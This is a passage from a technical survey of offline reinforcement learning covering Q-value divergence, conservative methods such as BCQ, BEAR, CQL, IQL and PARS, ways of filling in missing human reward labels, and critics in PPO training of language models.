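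Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters by training DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions, to control a simulated one-legged robot. In each experiment, one agent acted and produced the data, while a second agent learned from those data with the same algorithm but without acting.

| Dataset | How the first agent produced it | Result for the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | One million steps of training with very noisy actions | Unstable values and worse performance |
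| Concurrent | Both agents trained at the same time on the same steps | Worse than the first agent in every trial |
| Imitation | One million steps by a fully trained agent | Rapidly diverging values and no useful behaviour |

The concurrent experiment is the most informative because the two agents used the same algorithm and the same data, but only the first agent's values were stable. When the first agent overrated an action, it tried the action and the result entered the data, whereas the second agent never got to try the actions it overrated.

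The imitation result is more surprising, since every recorded action was good. It can happen because a log of good actions contains no evidence that other actions are bad. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) found the same problem with expert data from a simulated cheetah. An ordinary actor-critic method earned negative returns while its estimated values were large and positive, and a bigger dataset didn't help. Ordinary methods often did well on data from a random policy, because such a policy tries a wide range of actions. People who collect human demonstrations usually try to record only good ones, so their data may cause the same problem.

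### Self-excitation

An action's absence from the data explains why its estimated value is wrong, but not why that value grows without limit. In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) traced the growth to a feedback loop they call self-excitation.

Let *x* be a recorded state and action, and let *x*\* be the next state together with the action that now has the highest value there. Q(*x*) and Q(*x*\*) are computed with the same weights, so raising Q(*x*) by 1 also raises Q(*x*\*) by some amount κ, which raises the target for *x* by γκ. Fitting Q(*x*) to its new target raises Q(*x*\*) again, and each rise is γκ times the previous one.

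With κ = 1.1 and γ = 0.99, the factor is 1.089. An initial rise of 1 grows to a total of about 15 after ten rounds and about 790 after fifty. With κ = 0.9, the factor is 0.891 and the total levels off at about 9, so the feedback can magnify an error without causing divergence. In the two-state example of the deadly triad, κ was 2.

For a neural network, κ follows from the gradients. A small update at *x* changes the value at another point *y* in proportion to

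G(y,x) = ∇Q(y)·∇Q(x)

which researchers call the neural tangent kernel. For a single recorded pair, κ is therefore G(*x*\*,*x*)/G(*x*,*x*). For a whole dataset, Yue and colleagues collect these numbers in a matrix:

A = γG(X\*,X) − G(X,X)

Here X stands for all recorded pairs and X\* for all pairs whose values are used to compute their targets. The TD errors grow if A has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, meaning that some pattern of errors reinforces itself. Yue and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure, or SEEM. With one recorded pair, SEEM is positive exactly when γκ is greater than 1.

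They tested this predictor on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets for simulated robots. When they varied γ, values later passed one million only in the runs with a positive SEEM. The theory also predicts when a network will collapse. For a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent, the reciprocal of the TD error should fall in a straight line and reach zero when the network collapses. They fitted a line to steps 450 to 500 of one run and predicted a collapse at step 605, which is when it happened. Growth is slower with Adam, a more common optimizer. The values of a three-layer network grew with the cube of training time, so doubling the training time made them about eight times larger.

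The analysis assumes that the preferred actions and the pattern of gradients stabilize during training. Yue and colleagues observed this in their experiments but could not explain it. They also left out slowly updated target networks and limits on the policy, so a system with those safeguards may stay stable where the theory predicts divergence.

### What layer normalization fixes

A standard network becomes almost linear far from its training data, which lets κ exceed 1. In a small network with two inputs, Yue and colleagues found that changing the output at (0.1, 0.2) changed the output at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. Extreme actions therefore gain value whenever recorded actions do, and the maximum then selects them. With layer normalization, an update had the most effect at the updated point and less effect farther away.

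On one simulated walking task, layer normalization kept both SEEM and the values low, but weight decay and dropout, two common ways of making networks generalize better, did not. Training the policy to imitate the recorded actions also lowered SEEM, but it kept the policy close to the recorded behaviour, which might be poor.

Layer normalization helped most when data were scarce. Yue and colleagues kept a random 1% of the steps from nine robot datasets and added up the scores. Layer normalization raised the total from 50 to 300 for CQL, a method described below, and from 70 to 228 for TD3 with an imitation term. It made little difference on the full datasets. Randomly deleting steps breaks up the runs, which causes the same problem as the broken-off recordings in the section on the deadly triad.

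Stable values can still favour the wrong actions. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compared the size of recorded actions with that of the actions a trained critic valued most. In one dataset for the hopping robot, recorded actions averaged 62% of the maximum size. The critic's highest-valued actions averaged 95% without layer normalization and 94% with it.

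### Staying close to recorded actions

The method that Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proposed, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), treats actions unlike those in the data as unusable. With a table of values, its target takes the maximum only over actions that the log contains in the next state:

r + γ max Q(s′,a′), over all a′ with (s′,a′) in the data

If actions have predictable results and the log consists of complete runs, this method provably finds the best policy that takes only actions recorded in the log for each situation. That policy does at least as well as the one that produced the data, and it can beat every run in the log by joining the good part of one run to the good part of another.

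Exact matches are rare when actions are continuous, so BCQ trains a second network to propose actions like the recorded ones. It adjusts each proposal slightly and takes the best, using a weighted average of two critics:

r + γ maxᵢ[λ min Q̂(s′,aᵢ) + (1 − λ) max Q̂(s′,aᵢ)]

The inner minimum and maximum are over the two critics, and λ sets the weight on the lower estimate. BCQ is close to pure imitation with one proposal and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of proposals and the size of the adjustments grow. It matched or beat the policy that produced the data in every test, including one where the demonstrator acted at random 30% of the time, but plain imitation did better than BCQ on expert data.

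Kumar and colleagues considered this restriction too strict, because BCQ tends to reproduce how often each action occurs. If the data come from a random policy, imitating those frequencies produces more random behaviour. Their method, BEAR, allows any action that the data contain with reasonable probability and lets the policy choose freely among them:

maximize E[min Qⱼ(s,a)] subject to MMD(data, policy) ≤ 0.05

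BEAR takes the minimum over several critics' value estimates. It also uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the difference between two sets of samples. With only a few samples, MMD mostly detects actions outside the range of the data. BEAR learned well from random, mediocre and expert data, while BCQ did poorly on random data. Both methods still depend on the data containing a good enough action.

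### Lowering the values of missing actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lets the target consider any action but trains the values of missing ones down. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual TD loss:

α[log Σ exp Q(s,a) − Q(s,a_D)] + ½[target − Q(s,a_D)]²

The sum is over all actions, a_D is the recorded action and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is a smooth version of the maximum, so it lowers the highest values fastest. Suppose a state has four actions, all with a value of 1, and the log contains only one of them. The penalty lowers each missing action's value at a rate of 0.25α and raises the recorded one's at a rate of 0.75α. The TD loss keeps the recorded action's value near its target, but nothing counteracts the penalty on the other three. If the values were stored in a table,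 those three would keep falling for as long as training continued, though ever more slowly.

Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the estimated average value of the policy's actions in a state is no higher than the true average. The guarantee doesn't cover each action separately, because the penalty raises the estimated values of recorded actions. A version that only lowers values gives a looser bound that holds for every action. The proofs cover tables, linear models and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general.

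In the experiments, they subtracted the true value of each trained policy from its predicted value. A positive number means overestimation:

| Hopper dataset | CQL | CQL, lowering only | BEAR | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | −43 | −151 | 66 | 3.7 million | 24,050 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | 1,399 | 15 million | 2,470 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | 4 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |

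Taking the minimum of two critics' estimates is a standard way to limit overestimation in online reinforcement learning, but it failed completely here. Critics trained on the same data can all overestimate actions missing from that data, in which case even the lowest estimate is far too high.

CQL also learned to control a simulated robotic hand from human demonstrations. At turning a pen, imitation scored 34.4 and the better of two CQL versions scored 55.8, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. On three harder tasks, the better version beat imitation but still mostly failed, scoring 4.4, 9.9 and 0.35 against 1.5, 0.5 and 0.

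### Using only recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids the question of what missing actions are worth by never asking the critic about them. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train two functions, with these losses:

V: |τ − 1(u < 0)|u², where u = Q̂(s,a) − V(s)

Q: [r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a)]²

Every action *a* comes from the log. The term 1(u < 0) is 1 when *u* is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, V(s) is the average value of the recorded actions. At τ = 0.9, actions valued above V(s) count nine times as much as those valued below it, which raises V(s) towards the value of the best recorded action. V(s) approaches that maximum as τ approaches 1. V and Q are separate so that V reflects only good choices. With a single function, one lucky outcome could make an ordinary action look excellent.

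IQL then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by exp[β(Q(s,a) − V(s))]. A higher β favours the better actions more strongly.

A good action can still lose most of its influence if it is rare. Suppose the recorded actions in a state are worth either 1 or 0, and a share *p* of them are worth 1. The loss for V is lowest at

V(s) = τp/[τp + (1 − τ)(1 − p)]

At τ = 0.9, this gives 0.9 if half of the actions are good, 0.5 if one in ten is, and 0.08 if one in a hundred is. *ISEP* (2026) makes the same criticism, calling methods of this kind overly conservative when the best actions are rare. It trains V partly on actions that the current policy generates. According to the paper, V still can't exceed the optimal value, but the method again queries the values of unrecorded actions, which IQL was designed to avoid.

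### Penalizing actions that are impossible

The 2025 paper on infeasible actions makes a weaker assumption. Its method, PARS, doesn't directly penalize any action that the system could take. If a robot's controls range from −1 to 1, PARS trains the critic to give the lowest possible value to settings beyond ±100 or ±1,000:

[target − Q(s,a)]² + α[Q(s,ā) − Q_min]²

Here ā is an impossible action and Q_min is the lowest reward divided by 1 − γ. The penalty tends to make the values slope downwards beyond the edge of the data. Performance was worse when the penalized actions were too close to the range of possible ones, probably because the penalty also distorted the values of possible actions.

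PARS also uses layer normalization and multiplies every reward by a large constant. Larger targets require the network to distinguish more finely between similar inputs, so updating the value of a recorded action changes the values of actions outside the data less, which in effect lowers κ. Without layer normalization, the scaling didn't help.

On the two largest mazes in the benchmark, where a simulated four-legged robot must find a distant goal, PARS scored 66.4 and 51.4, compared with 22.4 and 14.2 for the best of ten earlier methods. PARS also used several critics and a search over about ten settings per task, so the penalty and the scaling may not account for the whole difference.

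### Long horizons and the choice of policy

Estimating even one policy's value from offline data can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the task, whatever method is used. Wang, Foster and Kakade proved this in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020) for cases where the features can represent every policy's value exactly and the data cover those features well.

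If each backward step multiplies an error by the feedback factor of 1.089, the error grows 71-fold over 50 steps and about 5,000-fold over 100. Averaging reduces random errors only in proportion to the square root of the number of samples, so undoing this growth would take about 5,000 times as many samples for 50 steps and 25 million times as many for 100. This worst case doesn't arise if the data come from a policy close to the one under evaluation, or if the features satisfy stronger conditions.

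The analysis behind BEAR also shows how quickly tasks get harder as they get longer. Its upper bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one contains the factor γ/(1 − γ)², which is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 at γ = 0.99. That factor multiplies the Bellman error and a measure of how far the policy can stray from the data, and this measure may be infinite.

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), Park, Frans and colleagues trained offline methods on up to 1,000 times as much data as usual, and many still levelled off well below the best possible performance. Shortening the effective horizon, for example with multi-step targets, helped substantially. However, a multi-step target depends on the recorded actions along the way, even if the new policy would not repeat them.

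Better values don't always produce better behaviour. Park, Frans and colleagues argued in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) that how a system derives a policy from its values often matters more than how it learns those values. Weighted imitation, as in IQL, made less use of the values than training a policy to increase Q directly while staying close to the actions in the data. Policies also failed in situations the data didn't cover, even when they had learned to act well in the recorded ones.

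The PARS paper gives an example in which the recorded actions form two clusters and the best action lies between them. Weighted imitation copies one cluster or the other and never tries the middle. Adding reward scaling and layer normalization to IQL raised its score on one of the largest mazes from 13.3 to 36.6, but PARS scored 66.4.

*Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites recent analyses in which turning values into a policy is often the limiting step. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) leaves the value learning of existing methods unchanged and studies only how to improve the policy. If turning values into a policy is the limiting step, collecting more human labels may improve a critic without improving what the system does.

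### When missing counts as bad

Pessimism about missing actions can override what people said about recorded ones. Suppose the log contains a single action in some state, and a person gave it −1, which ended the episode. The system could also have done something else, but nobody tried it. With a table of values, the methods would do the following:

- BCQ may choose only the recorded action.
- IQL sets V to −1, so the recorded action has an advantage of zero and the policy copies it.
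- CQL keeps lowering the untried action until its value is below −1, and then prefers the recorded one.

The person rejected one action and expressed no view on the other, yet all three methods choose the rejected action. With γ = 0.9, the step leading to this state gets a value of about −0.9, so the system also learns to avoid a state that may have a good way forward. A log of vetoes creates this problem, but a log of driving takeovers doesn't, because it contains the person's own action as well as the rejected one.

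Gulcehre and colleagues train a critic to rank each recorded action above the alternatives by a fixed margin. They warn that this favours common actions over rare ones, even when the common ones are poor. To counter this, they give more weight to actions from successful runs. With their settings, if a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, an action from a successful run gets about seven times the weight of one from a failed run. An action that appears in failed runs ten times as often as another appears in successful runs would still have more total weight.

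Even PARS, which directly penalizes only impossible actions, is designed to keep values outside the data below the best recorded value. The paper illustrates this by training a network on a function that rises with distance from the centre, using only points inside a circle. The paper counts lower predictions outside the circle as an improvement, although the function is higher there. It argues that a network has no information about what happens beyond its data, so the safe choice is to stay inside.

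Caution about actions missing from the data is sensible where a mistake could injure someone. Many of the people who supplied the labels might agree, but they didn't express that view in their labels. An engineer sets the degree of caution through α in CQL, τ in IQL or the limit on MMD in BEAR, and changing one of these settings can change which of two actions ranks higher even if the labels stay the same. The critic stores the result as an ordinary number, so a low value could mean that people disliked an action or only that nobody tried it.

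## Transitions that no human judged: fill in, predict or ask

A log can also contain steps with no recorded human judgment. To train on them, an engineer has to fill in a number for the missing reward in the TD target. The engineer could drop these steps instead, but then no label could spread back through them.

Suppose an assistant produces a report in four steps: it collects sources, guesses a figure, writes the draft and sends it. The reviewer gives the last step +1 and doesn't look at the others. If asked, the reviewer would have given the guess −1 and the other two steps 0. The engineer could enter zeros for the missing labels, or train a reward model, which in this case predicts 0.3 for each of them. The engineer could also ask about one more step and enter zeros for the remaining two. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

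| Step | What the reviewer would say | Value with zeros | Value with predictions | Value after asking about step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect sources | 0 | 0.73 | 1.54 | −0.17 |
| 2. Guess a figure | −1 | 0.81 | 1.38 | −0.19 |
| 3. Write the draft | 0 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| 4. Send it | +1 (judged) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The values in the last column are correct. Asking about step 1 or step 3 instead would have given the same values as filling in zeros, because the answer would have been 0.

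### Filling in zeros

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested the simplest choice. Their method, unlabeled data sharing (UDS), gives every unjudged step the lowest reward in the task, which they set to zero by rescaling. It then runs an ordinary offline algorithm (CQL in their experiments).

If people have labelled a share *f* of the records of some action, filling in zeros for the rest reduces its average reward from *r* to *fr*. When *f* is the same everywhere, every reward shrinks by the same factor, so the best policy doesn't change. Uneven labelling can reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose action A deserves a reward of 0.5 and action B deserves 1, but people labelled half of A's records and only a tenth of B's. The averages are then 0.25 for A and 0.1 for B.

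Yu and colleagues derive the resulting loss in performance, which they call reward bias:

Σ [d_data(s,a) − d_π(s,a)][1 − f(s,a)]r(s,a)/(1 − γ)

Here d_data and d_π are the shares of discounted time spent on each action in the combined data and under the new policy. The bias grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). The error from having too little data grows with the square of that factor, but adding unjudged steps reduces this error. At γ = 0.99 the two factors are 100 and 10,000, so filling in zeros should help most in long tasks with plenty of unjudged data.

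In the experiments, 10,000 steps had labels and the rest of the data had none. The maze task uses a simulated four-legged robot, and the hopper is the one-legged robot from earlier experiments:

| Task | Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | With zeros | With true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | Expert | Mixed | 17.2 | 82.7 | 83.1 |
| Large maze | Expert | Mixed | 0.7 | 33.1 | 50.2 |
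| Hopper | Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |
| Hopper | Expert | Mediocre | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Hopper | Mediocre | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |

Adding data lowered the score in the last two rows. In the fourth row, it lowered the score just as much with true rewards, so the zeros weren't the cause. In the fifth, the extra data helped when it had true rewards, so the zeros caused the drop. Yu and colleagues raised that row's score with zeros to 33.2 by keeping only the unjudged steps with high conservative value estimates.

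The zeros worked even when most of them were wrong. In the experiments with several robot tasks, about 60% of the unlabelled data succeeded at the task.

### What a zero means

Labeling an unjudged step 0 implies a judgment that depends on the scale. If people score approvals as 1 and failures as 0, the label marks the step as a failure. If they only record vetoes, as −1, then 0 is the best possible label and unjudged steps count as approved, as they did with takeovers. On a scale from −1 to 1, a 0 ranks the step above anything the reviewer criticized.

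UDS avoids that last problem by filling in the lowest reward on the scale. In the report example, entering −1 for each missing label gives values of −1.98, −1.09, −0.10 and 1. Starting at step 2 looks better than starting at step 1, so the assistant would learn to skip collecting sources. Rescaling so that the lowest reward is zero doesn't remove this problem, because the task ends.

Instead of setting an unjudged step's reward to zero, an engineer could set its value to zero. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studies this alternative. In the example, setting the value to zero would fix steps 1 to 3 at 0, so the reviewer's +1 would not spread.

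### Predicting the missing labels

A reward model can replace the zeros with estimates. Finn and colleagues reported in 2016 that reusing a reward model in unjudged settings often worked better than reusing the policy, because what counts as success changes less than how to achieve it. They also warned that a reward model may fail in settings that look different from the judged ones.

*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) applied this approach to a real robot arm. In reward sketching, a person moves through a video of the robot and draws a curve showing how close it is to finishing the task. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute. The researchers collected sketches for 894 episodes of lifting an object, 1,201 of stacking and 585 of lifting a cloth. They trained reward models on these sketches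 and used them to label datasets of about 37,000 episodes, so people had judged only 2–3% of the data for each task.

Annotators agreed on which moments in an episode were better but not on the overall scale. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained the model mainly on rankings. If the curve was more than 0.2 higher at frame *q* than at frame *t*, the loss was

max[0, R(t) − R(q) + 0.1]

where R is the model's prediction. The loss reaches zero once the model scores *q* at least 0.1 above *t*. A second loss separated successful frames from unsuccessful ones.

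The trained robot succeeded in 80% of lifting trials, 60% of stacking trials and 74% of cloth trials. When Cabi and colleagues trained the policy only on episodes from the task itself, its success rate was 0% in nearly every test. The reward model mattered because it made the recordings from other tasks usable.

A sketch of progress is more like a value than a reward, so summing it over time risks counting the future twice. The risk was small here because the finished state scores highest and episodes normally last 200 steps whatever happens. If success ended the episode, the robot could collect more reward by staying just short of the goal. Cabi and colleagues add that sketching doesn't suit cyclic tasks, such as walking, or tasks where speed matters.

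In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) tested how few labels a reward model needs. They used four tasks with a simulated arm and about 8,000 episodes per task. When every step of 16 to 47 episodes was labelled as success or failure, their best method performed nearly as well as training on the true rewards. Another method did about as well with only a list of 181 to 371 successful episodes, which didn't show when each success occurred. This method initially labelled success as starting at a fixed time, then trained two models on separate halves of the data and used each to relabel the other's half.

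The best step-level method also relied on zeros. It trained the reward model on the labelled steps and treated every step of the unlabelled episodes as a failure, although some were successes. A model trained on the labelled steps alone sometimes did no better than plain imitation, probably because all the labelled episodes were successful, so the model had few examples of failure to learn from.

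### How prediction errors enter the values

Prediction errors add up over steps, as errors from biased labels do. In the report example, the prediction of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the value of step 3, 0.57 to step 2 and 0.81 to step 1. Unlike a mistaken label, which affects one record, a model's error recurs wherever similar steps occur.

Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, give a bound on the total effect for linear models. The learned policy falls short of the best one by at most a term that depends only on the recorded transitions plus

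[2α/(1 − γ)]√E[σ(s,a)²]

Here σ is the reward model's uncertainty about a step, α sets the width of its confidence interval, and the average is over the steps the best policy would take. Like reward bias, this term grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). More labels can shrink it but can't change the first term.

A policy learns to favor steps that the reward model overrates, just as it does with a critic. Yu and colleagues argue that filling in zeros is safer, because the lowest possible reward can underrate a step but never overrate it. In their two mazes, a system that used a reward predictor scored 0.0.

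Cabi and colleagues saw such exploitation on the real robot. Early policies learned behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly, which they called "delusions". People then sketched some of those episodes, and the researchers retrained the model and the policy. Two or three rounds were usually enough. This remedy requires running the robot, so a purely offline system can't use it.

The cautious method that Zhang and colleagues build on, called PDS, subtracts uncertainty from each prediction:

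max[0, prediction − ασ]

A prediction of 0.3 with σ = 0.2 becomes 0.1 at α = 1 and 0 at α = 1.5 or more. When the model is uncertain enough, PDS gives the same result as filling in zeros.

The choice of learning algorithm can hide a poor reward model. Konyushkova and colleagues gave the same predicted rewards to two algorithms. CRR, which uses weighted imitation like IQL, performed nearly as well as it had with true rewards. D4PG, which trains the policy to maximize the critic's values directly, failed completely, although with true rewards it had learned something on all four tasks. The researchers suggest that CRR is more robust because the rewards affect only its critic, while its policy still copies actions from the data.

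### Choosing which steps to ask about

In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) describe a system that chooses an action at each step and decides whether to request a human judgment that reveals the reward. The system aims to maximize total reward, including rewards it doesn't see, minus a penalty *c* for each request.

A label is worth requesting only if it could change what the system does. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with a long path that forks at the end. Every route passes through the early states, so the rewards there can't affect any choice, and the system should ask only about the two ends of the fork.

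A system that values labels one at a time stops asking for them too soon. Suppose people have approved option A four times out of five and option B twice out of five. One more approval would raise B only from 0.4 to 0.5, and one more rejection would lower A only to 0.67. Neither answer would change the system's choice of A, so it assigns the next label no value, although twenty more labels might show that B is better.

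Krueger and colleagues therefore set the number of times to ask about each action as

N(s,a) = k × E × VOI/c

where E is the number of episodes left, VOI is the estimated gain per episode from knowing the reward exactly, and *k* controls how readily the system asks. With *k* = 1, 4,096 episodes left and a gain of 0.01, the system would buy 41 labels at a cost of 1 each, or 4 at a cost of 10. This rule did better than its competitors on the forked path, where it avoided useless questions. On a ten-state chain with a reward only at the end, it asked too much and did worse than methods that used simulations to choose one number for every state. These were small experiments with tables of values and no human judges.

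Researchers often estimate a neural reward model's uncertainty by training several copies from different random starting weights. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) used such an ensemble and asked about the pair of recorded clips on which the models disagreed most. If a share *p* of the models rate the first clip higher, their disagreement is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 for nine against one.

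On a scale where true rewards give 100 and a random policy gives 0, this method scored 93.5 in a small maze, compared with 78.2 for randomly chosen pairs. Fifteen comparisons were enough to approach the performance of true rewards on a million steps. In a traffic-merging task, however, randomly chosen pairs scored higher, at 110.1 compared with 89.0. Each of these scores is an average of only three runs, and a simulated judge made the comparisons. In a pilot study with six people, the method scored 122.6 in a larger maze, where true rewards gave 134.6.

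Disagreement identifies steps the models are unsure about, whether or not those steps matter. The bound from Zhang and colleagues suggests labeling uncertain steps that the best policy would take. Nobody knows that policy in advance, so their method, SURE, uses current estimates instead. It uses successor features to find steps that lead to the states with the highest current values, then selects the most uncertain of those steps for labeling. In several domains, they report that a small number of labels gave nearly the same performance as full labels. Because SURE relies on current estimates, it will select few steps from a good region that the reward model underrates with high confidence.

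Chaudhari and colleagues examined which labels help when the rest are set to zero. The most useful ones kept the system on the best path or helped it return after a mistake. Checking every possible set is impractical, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 states out of 100. Adding whichever state helps most, one at a time, takes about 1,000 trials and often did nearly as well as the best set, but each trial requires training a new policy and measuring its performance. Simpler rules need no trials. One favours the most frequently visited states, and another works backwards from the state with the highest current value. Choosing states uniformly at random did surprisingly well where rarely visited states mattered.

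### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

The success of any of these methods seems to show that the system learned what people wanted. Shin and colleagues checked this by replacing every reward in standard offline datasets with zero or with the dataset's average. They trained on the results with advantage-weighted regression, another weighted imitation method:

| Dataset | True rewards | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
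|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre data | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Cheetah, expert data | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

For the two robots, a reward that contained no information worked as well as the true one. Shin and colleagues judged only 5 of 17 datasets suitable for testing reward learning. An uninformative reward can work partly because, when every reward is zero, every advantage is zero too, so the algorithm gives all recorded actions equal weight and becomes plain imitation. Imitation is enough when the data are good, but not in the mazes, where the recorded robot was travelling to random places.

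In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, using rewards that were zero, random or the negative of the true ones. On several datasets, the resulting policies did better than both the policy that produced the data and a policy that imitated it, so imitation can't explain their performance. A few also beat policies trained on the true rewards.

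Their explanation combines pessimism about missing data with a pattern in the recordings. The hopper's episodes end when it falls, so the longest recordings show the best hopping. Suppose all rewards are zero and a pessimistic algorithm assigns −1 to whatever follows the last recorded step. With γ = 0.9, a run that breaks off after two steps is worth −0.81 at the start, and one that breaks off after four is worth −0.66. The longer run has the higher value because it stays within the data for longer. Li and colleagues call this tendency to favor staying within the data a survival instinct. When training the hopper and a walking robot on wrong rewards, they also removed the final step of each fall, which makes a fall look like an exit from the data.

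The effect disappeared when a recording's length was unrelated to its quality. Every recording of the simulated cheetah lasts 1,000 steps, and wrong rewards mostly gave results no better than imitation on that task. Wrong rewards also did worse than true ones on the varied recordings of the hopper and the walker, where a policy can stay within the data in many ways, some of them poor. The algorithm also mattered: CQL failed almost completely on the walker. Li and colleagues warn that the pattern in the data can also work against what the user wants, and then even correct rewards may not produce the right behaviour.

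### Separating the labels from the data

Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a system learned from people's judgments. The basic control is to train the same algorithm on the same recordings with zero, random and negated rewards. Li and colleagues turn the results into a measure of how much the data do on their own:

best possible return/(best possible return − lowest return with wrong rewards)

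If the best possible return is 100, a lowest return of 80 gives 5 and a lowest return of 20 gives 1.25. A more demanding test of whether the labels helped is to compare against the highest score that any uninformative reward achieves. Shin and colleagues used this comparison to choose their datasets. Shuffling the human labels among the steps would be another useful control, because it keeps the same numbers but breaks their connection to what people saw.

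Beating imitation isn't enough to show that reward labels helped, because Li and colleagues showed that offline learning can beat imitation even with useless rewards. This caveat applies to the experiments by Konyushkova and colleagues, where the reward models appear to have helped because imitation reached only one-third to two-thirds of the score with true rewards. The hopper result of 95.9 from Yu and colleagues is also hard to credit to labels, since the labelled steps were random behaviour and the unlabelled steps came from an expert. Yu and colleagues attribute gains of this kind to the quality of the added data.

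Stronger evidence comes from changing the labels and getting different behaviour from the same recordings. Cabi and colleagues obtained both lifting and stacking from one pool of episodes by using different sketches, although they also drew a quarter of each training batch from the target task. Shin and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They used the same 1,000 recordings of random movements of a cart with a pole attached for every set of preferences, so the preferences must account for any difference in behaviour. With one set, the system kept the pole balanced for 111 of 200 steps on average, compared with 23 in the recordings. With a second set it spun the pole clockwise for 128 steps, and with a third it spun it anticlockwise for 190, compared with about 72 in each direction in the recordings.

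## Value functions built on pretrained language and vision models

Most critics in the earlier sections learned their features from the task itself. Engineers now often build a critic from a model already trained on large amounts of text or images. They keep the model's network, add a layer that outputs a value, and train the resulting network on the labels.

Starting from a pretrained model could extend each label to more situations. For example, a reviewer might reject a report because the assistant guessed a sales figure. A network trained from scratch may represent that guess and a guessed date in a history report as unrelated. A pretrained language model probably represents both as guesses, so one rejection can lower the value of both. It may also lower the value of a clearly marked estimate, which the reviewer would have accepted. The model generalizes the label using similarities it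 learned from other people's text, and these may not match the reviewer's reasons.

### Partial answers and camera images as states

For a language model, the state is the question plus everything written so far, and an action adds one token (a word or part of a word). The state includes any guess the model has written, so the critic can value the same finished report differently depending on what came before it. As in most realistic tasks, though, evidence from one answer affects the critic's estimate for another only through the network's features.

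A single camera image can fail to show how far a task has progressed. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot hand that reaches towards a drawer and later passes the same spot while withdrawing. The two images look identical, but the first is four steps from the end of the task and the second is one. A model that estimates the remaining steps from single images learns the average, 2.5, for both. The image just before the withdrawal is two steps from the end, so when the hand withdraws, the estimate rises from 2 to 2.5 even though the task is closer to completion. Giving the model several recent images can fix this.

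Their own system starts from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions. It learns to estimate progress from the order of frames in videos of successful attempts, so nobody has to judge the intermediate steps. With 100 videos per task and a signal for success, it achieved nearly perfect results on nine of ten simulated tasks.

### The critic in PPO

PPO, an actor-critic method, is a common way to train language models. The model writes an answer and usually receives a reward only at the last token. The critic estimates the value of each partial answer, and PPO uses these estimates to calculate an advantage for every token. Training then makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Once a token's probability has changed by a set limit, often 20%, PPO removes the incentive to change it further in that round.

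Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) calculates the advantages by adding up TD errors:

A₀ = δ₀ + λδ₁ + λ²δ₂ + …

Here δ is the TD error with γ set to 1, r + V(s′) − V(s), and λ works as it does in eligibility traces. Suppose a solution has three steps, the critic's values before them are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, and the finished solution earns a reward of 1. The TD errors are −0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the advantages are:

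| λ | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

At λ = 0, training discourages step 1 because the critic's estimate fell after it, but at λ = 1 it encourages the step because the solution turned out to be correct. The critic's target is its current estimate plus the advantage. At λ = 1 this sum equals the final reward, so the critic learns without bootstrapping.

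### Why critics failed on long answers

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied PPO to a 32-billion-parameter language model that reasons at length before answering. Its answers soon became much shorter, and it solved only 5.6% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The researchers traced the failure to two common choices.

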